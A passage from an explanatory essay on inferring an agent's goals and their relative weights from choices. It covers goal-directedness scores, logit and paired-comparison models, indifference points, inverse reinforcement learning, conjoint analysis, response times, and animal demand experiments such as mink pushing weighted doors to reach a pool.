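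MEG already excludes that last case, because a utility function that is indifferent to everything predicts nothing and scores 0. It excludes the thermostat only if the observer leaves the thermostat's own output out of the list of possible goals. This is a choice, as Abel and colleagues say, but the observer can state it and others can check what follows. Clark (2026) answers the objection this way in *The Veto Variable*, arguing that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a stated set of candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures as tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions openly.

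The term "reference frame" suggests a comparison with speed, which is only partly right. Two people who measure a car's speed relative to the road will get the same number, and anyone who measures MEG with the same decisions, goals and conditions will get 0.19 nats for the even mouse. But physicists can also convert a speed from one frame to another. There is no rule for converting the lopsided mouse's 0.193 nats for cheese into its 0.357 nats for cheese and location together, and Abel and colleagues leave even a mathematical definition of their frames to future work.

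Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well each predicts behaviour. This would rule out the rock's desire to seem like a rock, which adds nothing to what physics predicts, but it would favour the narrow goal in CliffWorld over the real one. Clark notes the same limit, that a high score shows that an agent behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, but not that the function is the agent's own. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that there are limits to what behaviour can reveal about an agent's goals when its picture of the world is inaccurate, or when it meets conditions unlike those in which the observer watched it.

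## Estimating the relative weight of competing goals from choices

An experimenter can estimate the relative weight a mouse gives to food and warmth by having it choose many times between cheese and a warm place to sit, varying the amount of cheese and the warmth. A single choice shows little, because the mouse may have been distracted. The usual method for estimating the weights comes from economics, where researchers use it to study, for example, how people choose between the bus and the car.

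### The logit model

Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, start from the random utility model, which splits the utility of each option into two parts:

U = V + ε

V is the systematic part, which depends on what the option offers, and ε is a random part. The agent takes whichever option has the higher U at that moment. In the simplest version, V is a weighted sum of the outcomes:

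V = w_A × x_A + w_B × x_B

Here x_A is how much of outcome A the option delivers and w_A is the weight of that goal.

To turn utilities into probabilities, the experimenter has to assume something about the random part. The logit model assumes that each option's random part is independent of the others and follows a Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side. The difference between two such terms follows a logistic curve, so the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is:

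P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(V₁ − V₂) / s])

Here s is the choice noise. The agent chooses almost at random when s is large and takes the better option nearly every time when s is close to 0. The rationality parameter β in MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score is the inverse of s, 1/s.

The logarithm of the odds of choosing option 1 is (V₁ − V₂)/s, so each extra unit of outcome A that option 1 offers adds w_A/s to it.

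Suppose goal A has a weight of 2. The table shows what happens when option 1 gains one more unit of A.

| Starting point | Chosen before | Chosen after | Rise | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The options are tied, noise 1 | 50% | 88% | 38 points | 7.4 |
| The rival option leads by 4, noise 1 | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 7.4 |
| The options are tied, noise 2 | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 2.7 |

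The agent cares equally about A in all three rows, yet its behaviour shifts by 38, 10 and 23 percentage points respectively. An experimenter who measured only response size might conclude that A matters almost four times as much in the first row as in the second. The odds ratio corrects for the rival's lead but not for the noise.

Noise can include much more than trembling or inattention. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire list four sources that the economist Charles Manski identified: unrecorded features of the options, unrecorded differences between individuals, measurement errors, and the use of stand-ins for the variables that matter. If a mouse dislikes draughts and the experimenter doesn't record which end is draughty, this third goal looks like noise. Once the experimenter records the draughts, the noise falls and the fitted weights for cheese and warmth both rise, although the mouse hasn't changed.

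### Why choices fix only ratios

Suppose one mouse has weights of 2 for cheese and 0.5 for warmth, with noise of 1. Another has weights of 4 and 1, with noise of 2. In every possible choice, the second mouse's difference in utility is twice as large, but the formula divides it by twice as much noise. In general, for any positive number c:

(c × V₁ − c × V₂) / (c × s) = (V₁ − V₂) / s

So every probability is the same for both mice, and no number of trials can tell them apart. This result doesn't depend on the logistic curve. As Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire point out, multiplying all the utilities, including their random parts, by a positive number never changes which is highest. Researchers therefore fix the noise by convention, usually at 1, and the weight they report is really w/s.

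The ratio of two weights is free of this problem, because the noise cancels:

(w_A / s) / (w_B / s) = w_A / w_B

The effect of noise cancels out of the ratio of two estimated weights only if both weights come from equally noisy choices. If an experimenter estimates the weight of cheese in the morning and the weight of warmth in the evening, when the mouse is tired and its choices are twice as noisy, cheese will look twice as important relative to warmth as it is.

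A comparison can reverse depending on whether it uses weights or ratios. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, club access and other features, then fitted a logit model to each language model's answers.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
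| Fitted weight of club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 |
| Fitted weight of price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 |
| Extra price accepted for club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |

Gemini has the largest fitted weight for club access but accepts the smallest extra price for it. Its price weight is even larger, and the recorded features explain its choices better than they explain the other models' choices, as one would expect from a less noisy agent. The last row is the first divided by the second, converted into Hong Kong dollars, so it doesn't depend on how noisy each model is.

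This method can also fail when an agent's choices are too consistent. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini that it was booking for a student on a tight budget, it chose the cheaper room every time. The fit to such choices keeps improving as the weight on price increases, so no finite weight fits best. The choices show only that price outweighed everything else on offer. A wider range of stakes might reveal a point at which Gemini would choose the more expensive room, unless it will not trade a lower price for anything.

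### Paired comparisons

Sometimes the experimenter doesn't know what the options have in common and only wants to rank them. The Bradley–Terry model covers this case. It gives each option a positive strength, and the probability of choosing one option over another is:

P(i over j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

In the logit formula for two options, each option has a strength equal to exp(V/s), and the odds of choosing one over the other are the ratio of their strengths. Suppose a mouse chooses cheese over nuts in 75% of trials and nuts over seeds in 67%. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so if seeds have a strength of 1, nuts have 2 and cheese has 6. The model then predicts that the mouse will choose cheese over seeds with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If the experimenter tests this and the mouse chooses cheese only 60% of the time, a single scale doesn't describe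 its preferences.

Noise affects the strengths too. A mouse with the same preferences but three times as much noise would choose cheese over nuts only 59% of the time, so a small difference between two strengths may mean either a mild preference or inconsistent choices. Each strength also describes a whole option. To find out how much of the cheese's strength comes from its fat or its smell, the experimenter has to vary these separately and go back to the weighted sum.

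With more than two options, the logit model also makes the strong assumption that the relative probability of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Luce derived the formula from this idea in 1959, according to Train (2012) in *Logit*. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire show how the assumption can fail. A commuter has two roads to work that take equally long, and the second road splits in two for a short stretch. The logit model gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. But the split hardly matters, so one would expect the commuter to take the first road about half the time.

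Their remedy, the nested logit model, groups similar options together. In this example, the probability of taking the first road becomes 1/(1 + 2^m), where m is 1 if the two branches have nothing special in common and falls to 0 as they become practically the same road. The probability then rises from one third to one half. Someone studying the weights of two goals can usually avoid this problem by offering only two options at a time.

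### The indifference point

The most direct way to find the ratio of two goals' weights is to have the agent choose between the goals and vary the amounts on offer. Suppose one end of the corridor has a gram of cheese and the other has a heated pad that the experimenter turns on for a set number of minutes. The mouse has the same weights as before, 2 for each gram of cheese and 0.5 for each minute of warmth.

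| Minutes of warmth against 1 gram of cheese | Chooses cheese, noise 1 | Chooses cheese, noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 27% | 38% |
| 8 | 12% | 27% |

Both columns pass through 50% at four minutes. At this indifference point, w_A × x_A = w_B × x_B, and the agent is equally likely to choose either option at any noise level. The trade-off rate is therefore four minutes of warmth per gram of cheese. The noise affects only how steeply the percentages fall on either side of this point.

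The experimenter starts with stakes that are far apart, moves towards amounts at which the mouse chooses the two options about equally often, and runs most of the trials there. Noise still makes the estimate less precise. With 100 trials at four minutes, the standard error of the indifference point is about 0.4 minutes when the noise is 1 and 0.8 minutes when it is 2, so the noisier mouse needs four times as many trials for an equally precise estimate.

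A preference for one side also shifts the indifference point. If the mouse likes the left-hand end enough to add 0.5 to that end's utility, it will be indifferent at five minutes when the cheese is on the left and at three when the cheese is on the right. Testing with the cheese at each end and averaging the two results gives four minutes again. Reusens and colleagues swapped their rooms for this reason. In one of their two runs, the fitted model implies that Llama would choose the first of two identical rooms about 88% of the time.

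The rate's numerical value depends on its units (four minutes per gram is also 240 seconds per gram), so it doesn't show whether the mouse cares more about cheese than about warmth. Rates can still be compared between animals. If a second mouse is indifferent at two minutes per gram, it gives up less warmth for cheese than the first. This may be because it cares less about cheese or more about warmth, and the rate doesn't show which. Measuring both goals against a third would help only if the third mattered equally to both mice. Many animal experiments use effort for this purpose, increasing the effort an outcome requires until the animal stops working for it.

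### False beliefs

Noise cancels out of a trade-off rate, but the agent's beliefs still affect it. Suppose the cheese is always at the left-hand end, but the mouse believes it is there only half the time. Going left is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the mouse, so it will be indifferent at two minutes of warmth instead of four. An experimenter who assumes the mouse knows where the cheese is will estimate the weight of cheese at half its true value.

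Varying the stakes doesn't reveal the mistake, because the belief multiplies the weight at every stake. If the mouse is wrong about which end has the cheese, the estimated weight can be negative, as it might have been for the chicks whose food cup moved away when they walked towards it.

The experimenter can measure the belief on its own by offering a gram of cheese at the doubtful end and a smaller piece at an end the mouse has learnt to rely on. If the mouse is indifferent when the smaller piece weighs half a gram, it is treating the doubtful end as half as likely to deliver as the reliable one. The weight the mouse places on cheese applies to both ends and cancels, provided that a gram is worth twice as much to it as half a gram. Alternatively, the experimenter can remove the false belief by forcing the mouse to visit both ends many times before the choices begin.

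An agent's beliefs about the options are harder to determine when the options are descriptions. In the hotel experiment, Llama's accepted price for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when the prompt stopped mentioning the breakfast and evening cocktails that came with it. Reusens and colleagues suggest that the longer description had made the feature seem more important. But without those details, Llama may have expected less from the club.

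### Outcomes that don't vary

A choice depends only on differences between the options. If a cat sits outside the corridor, equally close to both ends, we can't tell from the mouse's choices how much weight it gives to safety. A terrified mouse would choose between cheese and warmth as a fearless one would, unless fear also made it more erratic.

A similar problem arises when two outcomes always occur together. If the heated pad is under the cheese, we can estimate the combined weight of cheese and warmth from the choices, but not the weight of each. The solution in both cases is to vary the outcomes independently, by moving the cat to one end on some trials and switching off the pad on others.

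### Satiation and goals that interact

For most animals, the tenth gram of cheese is worth less than the first, but the weighted sum values them equally. If the value of g grams is 2 × √g, one gram is worth 2, the same as four minutes of warmth, and four grams are worth 4, the same as eight minutes. The trade-off rate has fallen from four minutes per gram to two, so a rate is hard to interpret without the amounts at which the experimenter measured it.

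Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire allow for this by letting the x in the formula be any function of the raw amount, such as the logarithm of a journey time. If the experimenter enters √g instead of g, the weight is again a constant 2. Finding the right function takes trials at many different amounts. The mouse also fills up during the experiment, so its thirtieth choice may reflect a weaker interest in cheese than its first. Short sessions that each start with the mouse equally hungry therefore give a more consistent estimate than one long session.

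Goals can also change each other's value. Dry cheese may be worth little to a thirsty mouse unless there is water as well. Suppose each is worth 1 by itself and having both adds another 2:

V = 1 × cheese + 1 × water + 2 × (cheese × water)

Suppose cheese is worth 1 to a mouse when there is no water and 3 when there is. If the experimenter provides water on half the trials and fits a model with no interaction, the estimated weight of cheese will fall between 1 and 3, which is wrong for both situations. Adding the interaction to the model solves this, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of goals, and ten goals have 45 pairs.

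### Weights from sequences of actions

Outside the laboratory, agents rarely face a simple choice between two ends of a corridor. A mouse moving through a house makes a sequence of choices, each of which changes what it can do next. The maximum causal entropy version of inverse reinforcement learning extends the logit model to such sequences. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as a search for a model that matches the agent on a chosen list of features, such as grams of cheese eaten and minutes spent in warm places, and is otherwise as random as possible.

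Fitting the weights takes several steps:

1. **Record the agent's totals.** Suppose the mouse averages 3 grams of cheese and 10 minutes of warmth a day.
2. **Guess a weight for each feature.**
3. **Work out how a mouse with these weights would behave.** This starts from the last decision of the day and goes backwards. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus the average value of the situation it leads to. The value of a situation is the logarithm of the sum of exp(value) over the actions available there, and the mouse takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(value).
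4. **Compare the totals.** If the model mouse collects 2 grams of cheese and 14 minutes of warmth, the weight of cheese is too low and the weight of warmth too high.
5. **Adjust the weights and repeat** until the totals match.

For a single decision, step 3 is the ordinary logit formula with the noise set to 1. The weights are therefore relative to noise here too, and large weights may mean that the mouse has strong goals or just that it chooses consistently. The method also assumes a weighted sum of features, so it misses satiation and interactions unless the feature list includes them.

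The problem with the commuter's roads also arises here. Suppose the left-hand passage leads to a piece of cheese, and the right-hand passage forks, with an identical piece at the end of each branch. The model gives all three routes the same probability, so it predicts that the mouse will turn right two times in three. If a mouse with no preference for either side turns right half the time, the fitted weight of turning right is −0.69, as though the mouse disliked the right-hand passage.

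A more basic problem is that different goals can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a mouse begins and ends each day in its nest. It might not care about being in the kitchen, or entering the kitchen might be worth +3 to it and leaving −3. The mouse has to leave as many times as it enters, so the gains and losses add up to zero over any possible day. The two hypotheses therefore predict the same movements with the same probabilities, however long the observer watches.

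Delay creates a further ambiguity. If the mouse passes up two grams of cheese at the far end of the house for one gram nearby, it may have little use for the second gram, or it may give less weight to anything that comes later. Watching more of the same days won't show which, but an experimenter can find out by changing the house, for example by moving the two grams closer. An experimenter can also tell the kitchen hypotheses apart by letting the mouse learn that on some days it will finish in the kitchen, because entering then brings a gain with no later loss.

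### Averages over contexts and individuals

Social scientists often analyse choices without fitting a utility function. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes vary at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed a simple summary of these choices, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). It is the change in the probability of choosing a candidate when one attribute changes, for instance from female to male, averaged over the candidate's other attributes, the possible opponents and the participants.

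Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) object that people may misread this number as a measure of what most voters prefer. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, goes through their example of five voters who rank four candidates:

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
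| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Between two candidates of the same party, three of the five voters always choose the man. But when every candidate runs against each of the others, the men get 14 of a possible 30 votes and the women get 16. The AMCE of being male is therefore −2/30, or −1/15. It is negative because voters 4 and 5 rank both women above both men, while the other three care more about party and use sex only to choose between candidates of the same party. The AMCE combines the direction of each preference with its intensity, so the two voters' strong preference for women outweighs the other three's weak preference for men.

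Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto reply that the AMCE was always meant to measure the average difference in vote share, and under that definition the example is not a paradox. Men win three of the four contests between a man and a woman, but the women get more votes on average, partly because the female Republican beats the male Democrat five to nil.

A measure of preferences should include their intensity because it helps predict what agents will choose. Suppose every mouse in a colony prefers a blue dish to a red one when all else is equal, but would switch for a crumb more cheese. Counting preferences gives a unanimous result for blue, but when the amounts of cheese vary widely, the average effect of colour on where the mice eat is close to zero.

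Imai concludes that both sides' claims are true and that they disagree only about which quantity is useful, which depends on the application. The objection is stronger for the weights of an agent's goals than for elections. An AMCE of zero may mean that nobody cares about an attribute, or that half the participants want it and half want to avoid it. Similarly, an average over several mice doesn't show any individual mouse's trade-off rate.

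Imai adds that the dispute disappears if there are no interactions, either among the attributes or between the attributes and the people choosing. The AMCE then stays the same whatever mix of candidates the experimenter presents. This condition is hard to meet because it applies to the choice probabilities, not the utilities. In the logit example, the utilities contained no interaction, yet one unit of A added 38 points to the probability of being chosen at a tie and 10 when the rival was ahead. An AMCE for A would therefore shrink if the experimenter included more lopsided contests. Imai warns against making all values of each attribute equally likely without a reason.

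He recommends returning to a random utility model and including interactions between pairs of attributes. Caughey, Katsumata and Yamamoto (2021), in *Item Response Theory for Conjoint Survey Experiments*, also consider the standard approach limited for studying how people differ or how attributes combine in their preferences. However, model-based estimates depend on the model chosen, a dependence the AMCE was designed to avoid. With a single animal or a language model, the experimenter can often run enough trials to estimate that agent's weights, which removes much of the problem.

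### How long a choice takes

All these estimates depend on an assumption about how the noise is distributed. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that without one, choices can't reveal preferences at all. Suppose that on 60% of trials a mouse finds cheese better than warmth by 1 unit, and on the other 40% it finds warmth better by 3. It usually chooses cheese, but on average warmth is worth 0.6 units more to it. The logit model would wrongly conclude that the mouse values cheese more, because it assumes that the noise in the difference is symmetrical.

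Response times provide the missing information if easy choices are faster than hard ones. Suppose the mouse takes one second to choose when the options differ by 3 units and three seconds when they differ by 1 unit. The table compares this mouse with another, which values cheese 3 units more than warmth on 60% of trials and warmth 1 unit more than cheese on the rest.

| | Usually mild, for cheese | Usually strong, for cheese |
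|---|---|---|
| Trials that have ended in cheese after 1 second | 0% | 60% |
| Trials that have ended in warmth after 1 second | 40% | 0% |
| Final choices of cheese | 60% | 60% |
| Average advantage of cheese | −0.6 | +1.4 |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a simple condition on response times is enough to reveal which option the agent prefers on average, whatever the shape of the noise. In the corridor, the condition is that at every moment after the start of a trial, at least as many trials have ended in cheese as in warmth. The second mouse meets this condition, but the first does not.

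If strong preferences lead to fast choices, the trials that have ended by a given moment are those where the difference in utility was larger than some amount. The condition therefore means that, for every amount, cheese is better by more than that amount at least as often as warmth is. Adding up over all amounts shows that the average difference can't favour warmth. When the condition fails, as it does for the first mouse, the result is inconclusive because the experimenter doesn't know exactly how the difference in utility determines the time taken to choose.

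If the noise is symmetrical, response times can reveal a preference between two options the agent has never chosen between. Suppose a mouse has chosen between cheese and seeds, and between nuts and seeds. The experimenter finds the time by which the mouse has chosen cheese in half of all the trials offering cheese and seeds, and the corresponding time for nuts. If it is 1.2 seconds for cheese and 2 seconds for nuts, the mouse prefers cheese to nuts. This works because symmetrical noise makes the difference in value between the two options at least as large as its average on exactly half the trials, and those are the quickest choices.

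Decision times can also distinguish a strong preference from careful choosing. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. The average speed of this build-up, called the drift, is higher when one option is much better.

| | Hasty mouse | Careful mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Drift towards cheese | 1 | 0.5 |
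| Threshold | 1 | 2 |
| Chooses cheese | 88% | 88% |
| Average time | 0.76 seconds | 3.05 seconds |

A logit model would give both mice the same weight. Their choice times show that the careful mouse is less strongly drawn to cheese and makes up for it by waiting for more evidence. Stiff legs or poor eyesight may also slow a choice, so the experimenter should time the mouse on trials with only one option and subtract that time from its choice times.

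Even then, the weights are only relative, because the mouse would make the same choices in the same times if the drift, the threshold and the size of the fluctuations all doubled.

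## The price an animal will pay for an outcome

A hungry mouse that walks a few steps to a piece of cheese gives up very little. If it first has to press a lever fifty times, it uses time and energy that it could have spent on something else. Researchers who study motivation and animal welfare therefore make an outcome harder to get in steps and record how much of it the animal still gets. This method compares each goal with effort, rather than with another goal as an indifference point does, so an experimenter can rank many goals without testing every pair.

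The method works best when the animal can't get the outcome anywhere else. Hursh and Roma (2016), in *Behavioral economics and the analysis of consumption and choice*, call this arrangement a closed economy. A mouse that gets a free meal every evening may stop pressing at midday because it can wait for that meal, and an experimenter who overlooked the meal would conclude that the mouse had little interest in food.

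### Four measures from one set of prices

Suppose a mouse lives in a cage with two levers. One delivers a piece of cheese and the other a strip of paper for its nest. The experimenter changes how many presses each item requires and counts how many of each item the mouse takes in a day.

| Price in presses | Pieces of cheese per day | Strips of paper per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | 6 |
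| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 32 | 0 | 2 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 |

A demand curve is a plot of the amount consumed against the price, so each column of the table is one demand curve. Researchers have used four numbers to summarise such a curve:

- **Price elasticity** is the percentage change in consumption for each 1% rise in price. Researchers usually estimate it as the slope of the curve when both scales are logarithmic. Demand is inelastic when the slope is between 0 and −1, which means that the animal spends more in total as the price rises.
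- **The reservation price** is the highest price the animal pays. Psychologists have a similar measure called the breakpoint, the number of responses at which an animal gives up.
- **Total expenditure** is the price multiplied by the amount consumed, added up over all the prices.
- **Consumer surplus** is the most the animal would have paid for what it gets, minus what it does pay. If the items are free, this is the whole area under the demand curve.

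To find the consumer surplus for paper, we can value each strip at the largest number of presses the mouse would still make for it. Two strips are worth 32 presses each, two are worth 16 each, one 8 and one 2, for a total of 106 presses.

| | Cheese | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between 1 and 16 presses | −0.83 | −0.15 |
| Reservation price | 16 presses | 32 presses |
| Total expenditure | 324 presses | 206 presses |
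| Consumer surplus if free | 182 presses | 106 presses |

Elasticity and reservation price rank paper above cheese for this mouse, while the other two measures rank cheese higher. The mouse works hard for the few strips of paper it needs, but it would do little work for most of the many pieces of cheese it eats.

### Elasticity or consumer surplus

Welfare researchers took up elasticity because it seemed to separate needs from luxuries. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes the idea that an animal will pay almost any price for something it needs to survive and reproduce, but will soon cut back on a luxury as its price rises. The biologist Marian Dawkins recommended elasticity for this purpose in 1990. She objected that consumer surplus may overrate things an animal consumes in large amounts when the price is low, compared with things it needs only briefly. In the example,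 cheese has the larger surplus mainly because the mouse eats many pieces.

Alasdair Houston disagreed in *Demand curves and welfare* (1997). He argued that the prices an animal pays for a resource are a better guide to how much it benefits than how well it maintains its consumption as the price rises. Dawkins replied and Houston answered, both in the same year. The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because the two measures correctly answer different questions. In the example, the mouse would lose 182 presses' worth of value if all the cheese were taken away, compared with 106 for the paper. But if the price of both doubled from 8 to 16 presses, the mouse would give up six of its ten pieces of cheese and only one of its five strips of paper.

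In *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003) mostly favour consumer surplus. Their main objection to elasticity is that it confounds an animal's readiness to defend its consumption with its tendency to become satiated. Suppose a mouse would press up to 10 times for one lick of salt a day and not at all for a second. It would press up to 20 times for its first piece of cheese, 18 for the second, and so on down to 2 for the tenth. If each lick or piece requires 9 presses instead of 1, the mouse still takes one lick of salt but cuts its cheese from ten pieces to six. Elasticity is 0 for salt and about −0.23 for cheese, so salt looks more important. Yet the mouse would press more times for each of the first five pieces of cheese than for the salt, and its salt consumption stays steady only because one lick satisfies it.

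Elasticity also doesn't measure how much extra work an animal must do to keep consuming the same amount. This mouse makes 8 extra presses to keep getting its one lick of salt, but would have to make 80 to keep getting all ten pieces of cheese. Consumer surplus avoids both problems, and comes to 10 presses for the salt and 110 for the cheese.

Neither measure allows for the effect of income, which for an animal means its time and energy. A mouse that has to work harder for cheese has less time and energy left, and may eat less cheese partly for that reason. Researchers can study this effect by measuring income elasticity, the change in consumption when they cut the animal's budget, for example by giving it less time to press. Kirkden and colleagues could not decide whether income elasticity or consumer surplus measures motivation more accurately, but they found consumer surplus more useful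 because it doesn't require a single value for each resource.

### Essential value

Elasticity usually changes along a demand curve, so two animals can swap places depending on which prices the experimenter tests. Steven Hursh and Alan Silberberg tried to solve this in *Economic Demand and Essential Value* (2008) by fitting one equation to the whole curve. Yan, Foxall and Doyle (2012), in *Patterns of Reinforcement and the Essential Value of Brands*, give it as:

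log Q = log Q₀ + k × (e^(−α × Q₀ × C) − 1)

Q is the amount consumed at price C, and Q₀ is the amount the animal would consume if the outcome were free. The constant k sets how far consumption can fall, in powers of ten, and α determines how quickly consumption falls as the price rises. When α is small, the animal keeps consuming despite high prices, so the outcome has a high essential value.

The equation multiplies the price by Q₀, which gives the total price of getting as much as the animal wants. This is meant to make outcomes of different sizes comparable. If the experimenter cuts each food pellet in half, the animal needs twice as many to fill up, so Q₀ doubles and α should stay the same.

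Suppose a rat would eat 100 free pellets a day, with k = 2 and α = 0.0001. The equation then gives:

| Presses per pellet | Pellets per day | Presses per day | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 645 | −0.42 |
| 20 | 43 | 868 | −0.75 |
| 29 | 31 | 910 | −1.00 |
| 40 | 22 | 876 | −1.23 |

Although α is the same at every price, an experimenter who tested only low prices would call these pellets a necessity, and one who tested only high prices would call them a luxury. The rat works hardest at 29 presses per pellet, where elasticity reaches −1. Researchers call this price P_max and the amount of work at that price O_max. Doubling α would halve P_max.

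Because α falls as value rises, researchers often invert it. *Differential Gene Expression in the Prefrontal Cortex and Hippocampus* (2025), a study of rats that pressed a lever for methamphetamine, uses the formula EV = 1/(100 × α × k^1.5). This gives 35 for the rat in the table and 18 for a rat with twice the α.

The correction for size doesn't always work. In an experiment with hens that pecked a key for food, α fell as each feeding got shorter, so the same food appeared to have a higher essential value in smaller portions. Essential value also depends on the alternatives. Yan and colleagues fitted the equation to a year of British household purchases of baked beans, biscuits, fruit juice and spreads, and found that brands had a lower essential value in settings with more alternatives. A mouse's demand for cheese would probably fall in the same way if nuts were available. α therefore describes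 an animal's response in a particular setting, not a fixed property of the animal or the food.

### What mink will pay to swim

The best-known experiment of this kind asked what mink on fur farms lack. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long and dive for prey, whereas farmed mink live in wire cages with a nest box. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, housed eight male and eight female mink separately, each in a standard cage with doors to seven more compartments:

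- a pool measuring 1.5 by 0.5 metres, with water 20 cm deep
- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre wire tunnel
- new objects every day, such as packaging or a traffic cone
- a second nest site made of hay
- toys to chew, such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing, to show how much the mink valued extra space alone

Each compartment had a one-way entrance door. The experimenters weighted the doors with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 kg, keeping each weight in place for seven days, and recorded every visit automatically. Food was freely available in the home cage.

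The pool came first on all four measures. The mink pushed the most weight in total to reach it, pushed the heaviest door for it, had the largest consumer surplus from it and reduced their visits to it least as the door got heavier. Over the whole experiment, they pushed 17% more weight to reach the pool than to reach the hay nest, which came second, according to the journalist Susan Milius in *Consumer survey*.

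Mason and colleagues then locked individual doors for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of seven males and seven females.

| What the mink could not reach | Change in cortisol |
|---|---|
| Food | up 50% (standard error 16) |
| Pool | up 34% (standard error 11) |
| Hay nest | no increase |
| Empty compartment | no increase |

This is a valuable check because it doesn't depend on how willing the mink were to push doors. Mason and colleagues call the responses to losing the pool and losing food indistinguishable, but the figures support that only weakly. The rise was about 50% larger for food than for the pool, and with only 14 animals the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

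Cortisol may also have risen partly because the mink moved around more. The hormone helps the body release energy, and the mink that became more active without the pool also tended to show larger rises in cortisol (a correlation of 0.70). The European Food Safety Authority's review, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), attributes higher cortisol in mink that used a running wheel more to their activity. But activity probably isn't the whole explanation, since the mink's average activity rose significantly only when they had no food.

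### How good a measure is the door?

The heaviest door in this experiment was too light to show the most an animal would push. Females weighed about 1 kg on average and males about 1.8 kg, and most of them could push 1.25 kg to get into several of the compartments. In such cases the highest weight recorded depends on the doors the experimenter chose, and the animal might push much more.

Another 16 mink therefore faced doors of up to 3 kg. This time food was also behind a door, as a standard for comparison. The heaviest door the mink would push averaged 2.06 kg for food and 2.00 kg for the pool, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average was 1.69 kg for seeing their neighbours, 1.59 kg for a bowl of water too small to swim in, and 1.28 kg for toys. The lower weight for the bowl suggests that the mink wanted the pool for more than drinking.

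Cooper and Mason, in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, argue that the maximum price is a better measure than elasticity. When an entrance door gets heavier, an animal can visit less often but stay longer, and mink also used a resource more intensively when it was harder to reach. A count of visits would then show falling demand even if the mink swam as much as before. Total time in the compartment would also mislead, because it counts a minute of sitting by the pool the same as a minute of vigorous swimming. Measuring the maximum price doesn't require the experimenter to decide what counts as a unit of swimming.

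Elasticity also depends on costs that the experimenter doesn't control. Suppose a mink halves its visits when the door weight doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 kg. If the weight is the only cost, its elasticity is −1. But if walking to the door and squeezing through it takes as much effort as another 0.25 kg, the total price has risen only from 0.5 to 0.75 kg, and the elasticity is −1.7. In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough found that such baseline costs influenced their elasticity estimates. Even so, price elasticity, income elasticity, consumer surplus and reservation price agreed well across four years of experiments with mink.

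The maximum price measures the animal's greatest effort for a single visit, so it misses how often the animal wants to go. It also depends on strength, and a large male may push a heavier door than a small female who wants to swim just as much. An experimenter can correct for this by comparing the heaviest door each animal will push to reach the pool with the heaviest it will push to reach food.

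### Cues from the resource

In these experiments, the mink could often see or smell what was behind a door when they decided whether to push it. The sight of water might have made them want to swim. Farmed mink never see a pool, so they might not miss one.

Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, tested six mink that could visit food, a pool, a toy or a place where they might meet another mink. In one layout, cues from these resources were present at the doors. In the other, the resources were far away and behind screens. The layout significantly affected three of the five measures for some resources: the number of visits at the lowest price, elasticity and consumer surplus. It also appeared to affect the rate of expenditure, but not significantly. The maximum price was unaffected.

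Mink preferred food most in both layouts, but their motivation for toys fell when they could no longer see or smell the toys. As with the lamp and the cheese in the corridor, part of a mink's effort for a toy may be a response to the toy's appearance. But a cue can also reduce visits, because a mink that can see through the door that the social compartment is empty doesn't need to go in and check.

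The result gives some support to the maximum price, though with only six mink a moderate effect of the screens could have gone unnoticed. A measure that changes with the cues isn't necessarily worse. Warburton and Mason suggest that different designs suit different practical questions. The experimenter should let a mink see the water to find out what it would enjoy if it had a pool, but keep the water out of sight to find out whether a mink without a pool misses it.

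The cortisol results don't settle the second question, because those mink had already used the pool for weeks. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* (Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris, 2017) notes that demand experiments consistently show that mink value swimming, while other kinds of study suggest the opposite. Some scientists therefore doubt that swimming is a genuine need. The paper still concludes that the lack of swimming is a welfare problem, and that the choice of research method depends partly on values.

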